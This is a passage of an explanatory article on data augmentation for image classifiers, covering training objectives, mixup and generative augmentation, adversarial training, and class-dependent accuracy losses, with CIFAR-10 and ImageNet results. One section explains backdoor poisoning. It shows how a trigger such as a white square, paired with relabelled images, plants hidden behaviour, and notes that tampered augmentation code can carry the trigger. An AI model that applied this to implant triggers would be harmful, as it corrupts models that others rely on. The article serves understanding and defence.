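# Training data augmentation: its effects on generalisation and accuracy, and the risk of backdoors

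## What augmentation, generalisation and a backdoor are

Data augmentation is a technique in machine learning that enlarges a training set with altered or generated examples: a photograph flipped left to right, two photographs blended together, a picture that a generative model draws from a text prompt. Developers use it because labelled data is expensive and because a model trained on more varied examples usually makes fewer mistakes on new ones. The practice is old. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when Baird described a program that took an image and produced degraded copies of it. (Statisticians also use the term for an unrelated trick in Bayesian computation.)

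A badly chosen augmentation can unintentionally lower a model's accuracy. Augmentation code and image generators also supply training data directly, so anyone who tampers with them can plant hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the finished model. This section uses a small image classifier to introduce the terms needed to tell these outcomes apart.

### A classifier on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every image belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The official split in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* is 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class.

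The classifier is a function f with many adjustable parameters, θ. It turns an image into ten probabilities, one per class. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, scores each answer. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 for a frog rated 90% likely to be a frog and about 2.3 for a frog rated 10% likely. Training adjusts θ in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of images, to reduce the average loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

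The test images are not used for training or augmentation. They represent the images that the classifier will process in use, and a model generalises well if it does about as well on them as on its training images. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap. A model overfits when it fits details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

How far fitting and generalising can come apart is clear from an experiment that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran on CIFAR-10. They trained a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, on the true labels and then on labels drawn at random. These are their accuracies in per cent, without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and the gap that follows from them:

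| Training labels | Random crops | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| True | Yes | 100.0 | 89.31 | 10.69 |
| Random | No | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |

The network memorised all 50,000 random labels, even though they contained no pattern to learn, and its test accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. A perfect training score is therefore almost no guide to performance on new images. Random cropping, a simple form of augmentation, raised the test score by about three and a half points without changing the training score.

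A model with a small gap isn't necessarily good, since a classifier that scores 50% on both the training and test sets has no gap. Researchers use "overfitting" to mean a large gap or, in a stronger sense, a test score that gets worse as training continues. In ordinary training of deep networks, a large gap is common but a worsening test score is not.

### The training objective with augmentation

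Without augmentation, training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples (x, y), where x is an image and y its label. Augmentation adds a second average, over random transforms T:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{T}\, \big[\, \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average. If T flips the image left to right half the time, the inner average is half the loss on the original plus half the loss on its mirror image.

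T changes the image but not the label, so the formula makes sense only if the transform is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cat, which is still a cat when its image is shifted slightly. They formalise label preservation as the assumption that transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, exactly or approximately. Whether this assumption holds depends on the task as well as the transform. Rotating an image by 180 degrees doesn't change the correct label for a frog seen from above, but it turns a handwritten 6 into a 9.

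The training program can sample transforms instead of computing the inner average in full. At each step, it takes a batch of images, draws one random transform for each, and updates θ from the loss on the transformed batch. Chen and colleagues show that this update equals, on average, the one the full objective would give. Sampling matters because the number of variants grows fast. Shifts of up to four pixels in each direction give 81 positions, mirror images double that to 162, and 50,000 training images become 8.1 million, though these are far from independent of one another.

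The alternative is to draw some transforms once, before training, and keep reusing them. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, call this one-shot augmentation, and call drawing new transforms at each step streaming. They study finite groups of transforms (sets in which any two transforms combine into another and each can be undone). They prove, under smoothness and other regularity conditions, that a fixed random sample of on the order of log|G|/ε² transforms can be enough to bring the gradient of the full objective below a tolerance ε, where |G| is the size of the group. Standard streaming methods need on the order of 1/ε⁴. One-shot augmentation therefore reduces the number of transforms drawn, but the program must still recompute the gradient for every transform in the sample at each step.

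A developer can store a fixed augmented set and inspect it for tampering, but streamed examples are discarded after one training step unless someone logs them.

### Kinds of augmentation

There is no agreed way to classify augmentation methods. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (Xiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups, rule-based and generative. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses three: simple image transforms, methods that produce new image content, and compositions of other augmentations. Mixing also deserves its own group, because it changes labels.

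**Simple transforms** are single fixed operations such as a flip, crop, rotation, blur or change of colour. A horizontal flip, for example, turns a truck facing left into a truck facing right, and the image keeps the label "truck".

**Mixing** combines two training examples, labels included. In mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, the new image is a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel, and the new label is the same weighted average of their labels:

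$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight λ is random, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The method in *CutMix* (2019) pastes a rectangle from one image over part of another instead of blending the two, and weights the labels by area. A survey, *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022), gives the example of a cat picture with 30% of its area covered by a piece of an airplane picture, which is labeled 70% cat and 30% airplane. The cross-entropy on that image is lowest when the classifier predicts exactly those proportions.

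Neither method quite fits the objective above, where y stays fixed. The objective can cover them if T takes two labelled examples and returns one new labelled example, with the average taken as before. The augmentation is then no longer "label-preserving", so altered labels in the training data are no longer a sign that something is wrong.

**Composed and learned policies** chain simple operations, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness. They differ in how they choose the chain. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search a fixed set of standard image operations for the combinations that train the best classifier. RandAugment searches a smaller space. TrivialAugment does not search and, according to *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), picks one transform at random for each image. AugMix runs several random chains on the same image and blends the results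 with the original. Because it mixes versions of a single image, the label stays the same, unlike in mixup.

**Generative augmentation** takes its new examples from a generative model. A developer with too few frog images might prompt Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with "a photo of a frog" and label the results "frog". Prompts built from class names are common, according to *Beyond Cropping and Rotation* (2026), though other methods start from a real training image and have the generator vary it. For text, a language model can create new examples by rewriting sentences. Training minimises the usual average loss over the original and generated examples together. Xiang and colleagues generate five new images for each original and give them the original's label. This assumes that the new images still show the same class, which a generator, unlike a flip, can change.

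### Adversarial training

A small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer even though a person would hardly notice any difference. Such an altered image is an adversarial example. Adversarial training is the standard defence. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write its objective in this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|d\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i + d),\, y_i\big)$$

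Here d is a perturbation added to the pixels and ε is the bound on its size. A common bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the perturbation can change each colour intensity by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A cat still looks like a cat after a change this small, so the label stays correct.

Adversarial training replaces the augmentation objective's average over random transforms with a maximum over small perturbations. It is therefore augmentation with the worst available transform. Because the worst transform depends on the classifier's current parameters, the program has to search for it again at every step, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation, then repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss and trims the result back inside the bound. This finds a bad perturbation, though not necessarily the worst.

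Chen and colleagues accept that the literature also uses "augmentation" for training on random or adversarial noise, but they consider this fundamentally different from what they study, because flips and rotations exploit a symmetry that the data really have and added noise does not. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) fit augmentation and adversarial training into one framework but still treat them as separate dimensions. Augmentation enriches the distribution that the model trains on, while adversarial training guards against the worst case near each input. A developer can combine them, as the paper's own training procedure does by first enriching each batch and then perturbing it.

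The broad usage makes the two objectives easy to compare, but they behave differently. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

### Poisoning, backdoors and their lookalikes

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning by its aim. Availability attacks degrade the model's overall performance, targeted attacks change its answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks make it misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

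Suppose an attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some CIFAR-10 training images and relabels them all "airplane". The classifier learns the ten classes as usual, but it also learns to associate the white square with "airplane", which is called the target class. It then classifies a frog with a white square as an airplane, while still classifying frogs without the square correctly. Because the attacker changed labels, this is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their original labels. This is more realistic when someone other than the attacker labels the data, but it typically takes more poisoned images.

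NIST's definition of a trigger covers any transformation or insertion, so a trigger need not be a patch. A rotation or a blur qualifies, and both are also everyday augmentations. The trigger must be rare in normal use, because a common one would cause visible errors and reveal the attack. The attacker also has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger. Planting it doesn't require access to the stored dataset, since NIST also lists control of source code, including third-party libraries, as a way to plant a backdoor.

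An attacker creates an adversarial example by computing a change to an input that fools a finished model, without tampering with the model's training. The change is often specific to one image, but researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images. A universal perturbation behaves much like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody planted it during training.

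A classifier can learn a shortcut by accident, with no attacker involved. If nearly every airplane in the training set had blue sky around it, the classifier might treat blue as evidence of an airplane and mistake a frog on a blue towel for one. This too can look like a backdoor, with "blue background" as the trigger. NIST reports a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without further assumptions about the attack. Calling a behaviour a "backdoor" is therefore partly a claim about where it came from, and examining the data may not be enough to confirm that claim.

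### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, one percentage point is 100 images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated adversarial attack. Many papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues, for instance, reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a bound of 8/255, which is a robust accuracy of 56.8%. That figure applies only to that attack and bound. A stronger attack can only find more failures, and NIST notes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against better ones.

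Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. It should be compared with the rate for an untampered classifier, which is not always zero. Rance and colleagues, who call the measure "trigger accuracy", report 10.08% for an untampered CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.43%. This is about the rate expected when a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. In another of their experiments, on handwritten digits, the attack was meant only to make the classifier label images of 1 as 0, and the untampered classifier scored 0.00%.

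Anyone with the model and some labelled test images can measure clean accuracy, and can measure robust accuracy by running a published attack. Measuring attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, because it has to be added to the test images. Researchers who plant a backdoor to study it can report the rate precisely because they, like an attacker, know the trigger. A developer who only suspects a backdoor has the same 10,000 test images as everyone else, probably none of which contain the trigger, and would have to guess whether to try a white square, a rotation, a blur or something else.

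## How augmentation improves generalisation

Augmentation improves generalisation when a model trained with it gets more new inputs right than the same model trained without it. The new inputs must be unaltered and must come from the distribution that the developer intends the model for. The gain is then a difference between two clean accuracies on the same test images:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{test}}(\text{with augmentation}) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{without augmentation})$$

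Training accuracy doesn't reliably measure generalisation. Random crops helped a network generalise in experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, even though it already fitted its training images perfectly. A strong augmentation can lower training accuracy, because altered images are harder to fit. A gain in clean accuracy also doesn't imply a gain in robust accuracy, because an attacker searches for the worst perturbation, which an ordinary test set doesn't contain.

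Researchers explain the gain in three ways that overlap considerably: augmentation teaches the model a symmetry of the data, acts as a regulariser, and partly substitutes for extra data.

### Averaging over transforms

If the same classifier were trained many times, each time on a different random sample of images, its score for a given picture of a frog would vary from run to run. Variance is how much the scores spread out, and bias is the difference between their average and the correct score. A shortage of training data mostly increases variance.

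Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over a group of transforms cuts variance and leaves bias alone, provided the transforms are exact symmetries of the data. Let f be any function of an image, such as a classifier's score for "frog". The orbit of an image x is the set of all its transformed versions gx, and the orbit average f̄(x) is the mean of f over that set. For a random image X,

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)\big]$$

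The last term is the spread of scores within an orbit. It can't be negative, so the averaged score never varies more than the original one.

If an image of one frog and its mirror image have scores of 3 and 5, and those of a second frog have scores of 6 and 8, the four scores have a variance of 3.25. Averaging the scores within each pair gives 4 and 7, which have the same mean (5.5) but a variance of 2.25. The difference of 1 is the variance within each pair, which comes only from the direction the frog faces.

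The same identity holds for the loss and its gradient. The gradient of the augmented objective is an orbit average, so it depends less on which way the frogs in the training set happened to face. Proving that this produces a better network requires further assumptions. One of Chen and colleagues' results requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks don't have. In their small experiment, however, flips and crops did raise the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, and the benefit was larger when the network was trained on only half the images.

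Real transforms are rarely exact symmetries. Most photographs of trucks are roughly level, so a training set full of tilted trucks no longer matches the original data, and averaging over tilts reduces variance but adds some bias. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, describe this trade-off with a single quantity, the group diameter, the furthest that any transform in the group can move an input. Increasing the diameter reduces how much information the model retains about individual training examples, but shifts the augmented data further from the original distribution. Their theorems bound the generalisation gap, not accuracy.

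Symmetry does not fully explain why augmentation helps. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary network trained with random flips to networks with the symmetry built in, which always give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. The ordinary network did better on small and medium training sets, and the symmetric networks caught up only as the training set grew.

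In a second experiment, they built ten classes, each consisting of rotations of one CIFAR-10 image, and trained with flips and crops. Both augmentations helped, crops especially, even though they produce images that no rotation could. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than learning a true symmetry.

### Noise as a penalty

Regularisation is anything that helps prevent a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by adding a penalty to the loss. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that adding random noise to the inputs amounts to such a penalty.

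The derivation is short for linear regression. The model predicts wx for a target y, and the loss is the squared error. Training replaces x with x + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance s², and draws fresh noise each time. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (wx-y)^2 + 2w(wx-y)\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] = (wx-y)^2 + s^2w^2$$

The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero. With several inputs and independent noise on each, w² becomes the sum of the squared weights, which is the same penalty that weight decay uses.

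Suppose there is a single training point, x = 2 and y = 2, and s² = 1. Without noise, the loss is (2w − 2)², and the best slope is 1, which fits the point perfectly. With noise, the loss is (2w − 2)² + w², or 5w² − 8w + 4. Its derivative, 10w − 8, is zero at w = 0.8. The model then predicts 1.6 at the training point instead of 2, so it fits its training data worse.

A slope of 0.8 predicts new data better than a slope of 1 if the true slope is below 0.9, and worse if it is above. For example, using 0.8 instead of 1 reduces the error in the slope from 0.5 to 0.3 if the true slope is 0.5, but increases it from 0 to 0.2 if the true slope is 1.

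Nobody knows the true slope in advance, but one can work out when the noise pays on average. Suppose the true slope is β and the measured y is 2β plus a random error of variance σ². Without input noise, the fitted slope is right on average and has a variance of 0.25σ². Training with input noise multiplies the fitted slope by 0.8, which gives it a bias of −0.2β and a variance of 0.16σ². Its mean squared error is lower when

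$$0.04\beta^2 + 0.16\sigma^2 < 0.25\sigma^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad |\beta| < 1.5\,\sigma$$

With n measurements at x = 2 instead of one, both variances shrink by a factor of n but the bias stays the same, so the condition tightens to |β| < 1.5σ/√n. Input noise that reduces error with one measurement can therefore increase it with a hundred. The same pattern appears in experiments on real images.

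For a neural network, Bishop's penalty applies to the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so it favours functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. This result holds only for small noise, except in a linear model, which has no curvature, so the formula is exact at any noise level. The formula doesn't directly cover flips and crops, which are not small noise.

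Geiping and colleagues measured a different regularising effect for ordinary transforms. In a network trained without augmentation, the gradients become less noisy as the network overfits. Random transforms kept them noisy late in training. The networks with the noisiest gradients at that stage ended in flatter minima, where the parameters can move further before the loss reaches a set level. Flat minima correlate with good generalisation, though the cause is less clear. Reusing four fixed versions of each image produced less gradient noise than drawing new versions at every step.

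### Affinity and diversity

A developer can't tell from this which augmentation to choose. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) compared 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and proposed two measurements to explain why some worked better than others.

Affinity measures how far an augmentation moves images away from what a model already recognises. Train a model m on clean data, then compare its accuracy A on an augmented validation set with its accuracy on the original one:

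$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}})$$

If the model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on rotated copies, the rotation's affinity is −20 percentage points. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, on the reasoning that more varied data are harder to fit.

Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy by itself. Rotating half of the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy more than two points above the 89.7% baseline. Among equally diverse augmentations, those with higher affinity did better, and more diversity generally helped when affinity was equal. When the team varied how often training applied a 60-degree rotation, from 10% to 90% of the time, accuracy peaked somewhere in the middle. Augmentations helped only if they increased the number of distinct training images,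 and altering each image once before training doesn't increase that number.

Measuring diversity takes a full training run, after which one could simply measure test accuracy. Diversity doesn't distinguish useful variety from damage either, because images that no longer show their class are also hard to fit. Affinity detects some of this damage.

The networks in this study are old, but later work still uses the ideas of affinity and diversity. *DivAug* (2021) found some trade-off between the two and suggested that there may be an ideal balance. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) applies both ideas to text written by language models, across 12 classification datasets. It measures diversity by the size of the vocabulary and the spread of the texts in a model's internal representation, neither of which requires training a classifier.

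### The exchange rate with real data

Another way to value an augmentation is to ask how many extra real images would have given the same gain. Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but about 200,000 images in the version they used. They fitted one curve of accuracy against training-set size for each augmentation, and a reference curve for training without any. Each curve has the form f(x) = ax⁻ᶜ + b, and the exchange rate is

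$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

In words: find the accuracy that x images give with augmentation, look up how many images give that accuracy without it, and subtract x.

With a base of 50,000 images, the random policy TrivialAugment helped about as much as adding 100,000 more, but its benefit fell quickly as the base grew. Horizontal flips helped much less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated beyond the available data. This resembles the noisy slope example, where more data reduce the variance but not the bias. TrivialAugment produces many images unlike anything in CINIC-10, so it adds more bias than flips do.

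The rate also depends on the test set. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, noise and similar corruptions, strong augmentations improved accuracy more than any number of additional ordinary images did. This benefit matters to someone who expects blurry photographs, but it is distinct from the gain on clean test images.

The idea has since spread beyond image transforms. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a version of it to training AI agents, using a discount factor κ between 0 and 1 to convert the number of synthetic examples into an equivalent number of real ones. The factor depends on how much synthetic data the developer has already added per real example.

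### When generated images add accuracy

Flipping images of frogs adds only the information that a frog's mirror image still looks like a frog. A generative model may add more, depending on its own training data. If it was trained on billions of outside images, the images it generates add information that the classifier's training set lacks. If it was trained only on the classifier's training images, it adds only the assumptions about images built into its design.

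Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, fitted an exchange rate for both cases. For CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model trained from scratch on the classifier's own images, they obtained

$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \simeq 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)$$

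where n_syn generated images do the work of n_real additional real ones. Starting from 5,000 images, a developer would need about 6,700 generated images to match 5,000 more real ones, and about 23,800 to match 10,000. The returns diminish because generated images resemble one another. On a measure of variety within each class of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, real images scored 2.09 and generated ones 1.17.

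These curves are rough. Wang and colleagues say that matching real data always takes a larger number of generated images, but at a base of 25,000 their formula gives about 20,200 generated images for 25,000 real ones. Still, the difference between the two kinds of generator is too large to be explained by the fit. On ImageNet-100, with a base of 26,000, matching another 26,000 real images takes about 33 generated images per real one if the generator was trained from scratch. With Stable Diffusion 3, which had been trained on a large outside dataset, it takes about 1.6.

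In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) tested the from-scratch case more widely, with four generators, four classifiers and six datasets. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for two of the classifiers, ResNet-18 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2. The last two columns show accuracy after adding one image per real image, either generated by a diffusion model or made by transforming a real image in the traditional way.

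| Classifier | Real images | Nothing added | Generated images added | Transformed images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9,000 | 84.20 | 86.26 | 87.25 |
| ResNet-18 | 45,000 | 94.85 | 94.44 | 95.11 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 9,000 | 61.04 | 71.01 | 66.85 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 45,000 | 82.52 | 86.76 | 85.77 |

Generated images helped both classifiers when real data were scarce. With the full training set, they still helped ConvNeXt-V2, which had plenty of room to improve, but slightly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, which had little. Kua and Song's theory explains part of this, since it implies that the gain can't exceed the difference between the classifier's current error and the lowest error its architecture allows.

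With a fixed number of epochs, adding images also increases the number of parameter updates, so some of the improvement over the "nothing added" column may come from longer training. The last two columns have equal numbers of updates, so comparing them is fairer. In that comparison, the result depends on the classifier. Across the whole study, traditional augmentation matched most of the largest gains without requiring a trained generator.

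Kua and Song also measured how far generated images differ from real ones. Their measure, which is similar to affinity, is the largest gap between any one classifier's error rates on the two kinds of image. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, this gap was 0.03 for the diffusion model in the table. It was 0.77 for a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator with blurrier output, whose images helped less. When the diffusion model was trained on only a fifth of the data, its gap rose to 0.13. Scarce data gives the classifier more to gain from generated images but leaves the generator with less to learn from.

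Two studies of specialised images found that generated images can help but don't fully replace real ones. *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) started with 25 real images per class of light patterns distorted by turbulence. Adding generated images improved ResNet-18 substantially, but it still did worse than with 75 real images per class. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) found that adding generated images of embryos from fertility treatment could help even when the real dataset was already large. When generated images replaced real ones, however, accuracy fell significantly once they made up more than 60% of the set. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts a pretrained diffusion model with as few as 20 to 50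 real images, and presents this as a promising way to learn rare events.

The strongest evidence against relying on generators when data is scarce comes from Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*. They had 362 photographs of simulated injuries, taken for a robot that sorts casualties after a disaster, and used each of several methods to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. Without augmentation, their classifiers predicted the most common class every time. Several generators improved on that, although balancing the class sizes could explain part of the gain. No generator consistently beat AugMix, which takes very little compute. Some generators had memorised their training photographs, and others produced impossible anatomy. The hardest failure to notice was a plausible, clean, well-lit picture of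 a textbook injury, which was easier to classify than a real photograph and so did little to improve the classifier.

That suggests generating difficult examples on purpose. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a classifier for a few epochs, find the images it is slow to learn, and make new versions of only those. They use a diffusion model to add noise to each image and then remove it, which keeps the main features but changes incidental details. Augmenting only these images, 30% to 40% of the data, raised accuracy by up to 2.8% and worked better than augmenting the whole dataset. Plain copies of the same images worked less well, because the network also learns the incidental details repeated in each copy.

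The benefit also depends on what varies in the generated images. On photographs of aircraft, *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) found that new backgrounds kept helping as their number grew, while altered colours and textures helped only in small amounts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that several recent text-to-image models produced much better training data from detailed captions than from bare class names, particularly when every caption was different. A developer who prompts such a model 5,000 times with "a photo of a frog" may get attractive pictures with little variety.

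## How augmentation lowers accuracy without an attacker

Augmentation can lower clean accuracy, making the gain defined above negative, even when the developer is careful and nobody has tampered with the data. Robust accuracy can fall for different reasons, and a backdoor attack can reduce clean accuracy as a side effect.

### Transforms that change the label

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes a 9, but the training program keeps the label "6". Suppose a training set has as many 6s as 9s, a rotated 9 looks exactly like a 6, and the program rotates each image with probability p. Then a fraction p of the 6-shaped images used in training are rotated 9s labelled "9", and the rest are upright 6s labelled "6". Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier predicts those proportions. With p = 0.1, it gives "6" a probability of 90% and still answers correctly. With p = 0.5, it gives each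 label 50% and can only guess. Occasional wrong labels therefore reduce the classifier's confidence before they reduce its accuracy, at least when data are plentiful.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves a related result for squared error. If a transform changes the correct answer but the example keeps its old label, a model with enough capacity to fit every transformed example must learn a function that differs from the true one. A larger network doesn't fix this, because it only fits the wrong labels more closely.

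A crop usually does less damage than a rotation that turns a 6 into a 9. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) points out that many augmentation strategies used in practice violate the assumption that every transform preserves every label. It proposes a weaker assumption, that a transform may leave an image that belongs to no class but never turns one class into another. A crop that cuts the frog out of a photograph and leaves only the pond satisfies this assumption, while the rotated 6 does not. The pond image is still harmful if it keeps the label "frog", because the classifier may learn to treat water as evidence of frogs.

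Whether a crop preserves the label also depends on the class. Balestriero and colleagues ran six pretrained classifiers on smaller and smaller crops of ImageNet photographs. On average, recognition held up until the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy started to fall at around 50%. The test in effect measures affinity class by class. A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the object is gone, but all six networks showed the same pattern. A single crop setting can therefore leave some classes with far fewer usable training images than others, even in a balanced dataset.

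Label preservation is harder to guarantee for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) calls the probability that a label survives the "safety" of a method. Safer methods don't always work better. Randomly swapping or deleting words improved performance more than inserting words or substituting synonyms, although insertion and substitution are more likely to preserve the label. A few wrong labels can be acceptable if the training text becomes more varied.

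### Classes that lose while the average rises

Developers usually choose the strength of an augmentation by its effect on average accuracy, but the average can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with random crops. They varied the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep, from 100% to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "academic gown" from 62% to 40% and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

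They also tested, for each class, the hypothesis that cropping had helped. They rejected it at 99% confidence for 2.6% of classes, when chance alone would account for about 1% at most. For two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small vision transformer, they rejected it for 0.0% and 0.7% of classes, which is no more than chance would produce.

These losses can carry over to other tasks. The team froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, an image dataset with 10,000 classes of living things. Stronger cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. Someone who downloads a pretrained network can therefore lose accuracy because of an augmentation they didn't choose.

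Some of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each image has one official label, although many images show several objects, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the cropping experiment with ten networks per setting. They scored each network on the original labels and again on a revised set, in which human annotators had checked each image's plausible labels and any of those labels counted as correct.

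On the original labels, 83 classes were more than four points less accurate under the strongest cropping than at their best setting. On the revised labels, only 37 were, and none lost more than 11 points. The 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels fell by an average of 5% on those labels but only 1% on the revised ones. "Barn spider" lost 16 points on the original labels, but on the revised labels it was most accurate under the strongest cropping. Most of its apparent loss came from the network switching from one acceptable name to another.

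The remaining losses are harder to dismiss. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that stronger cropping made more common, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% involved classes with nearly the same meaning. The last 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow, and are the most worrying because ambiguous labels don't explain them.

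Cropping causes such confusions by making different classes look alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Accuracy then falls on the "wheel" class because of how the "car" images were cropped.

This also explains why it doesn't work to stop cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed. When Balestriero and colleagues tried this, those classes still lost accuracy. They suspected that augmenting most of the data biases the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted cropping for the classes that other classes' images were being mistaken for, such as "car". For each one, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of two errors: missing images of that class and wrongly assigning other images to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original labels.

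| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Mild for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| None for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that absorb errors | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The adjusted policy gave the harmed classes nearly half the accuracy gain that mild cropping would have given them, and lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Some of that gain may not carry over to new images, because the team chose the crop strengths using the same validation images it used for scoring. Removing crops from the harmed classes greatly lowered their accuracy. This fits the wheel example. If the program never crops pictures labelled "wheel", nearly every close-up of a wheel in training comes from a picture labelled "car".

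Other augmentations have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup could worsen confusion between related classes on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines mixing methods more generally. Label changes can't be the whole explanation, however, because Balestriero and colleagues also found class-dependent losses in accuracy from weight decay, which doesn't alter the images.

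### Correct extra data can still raise the error

An augmentation can lower accuracy even when every label it produces is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows how this happens in linear regression.
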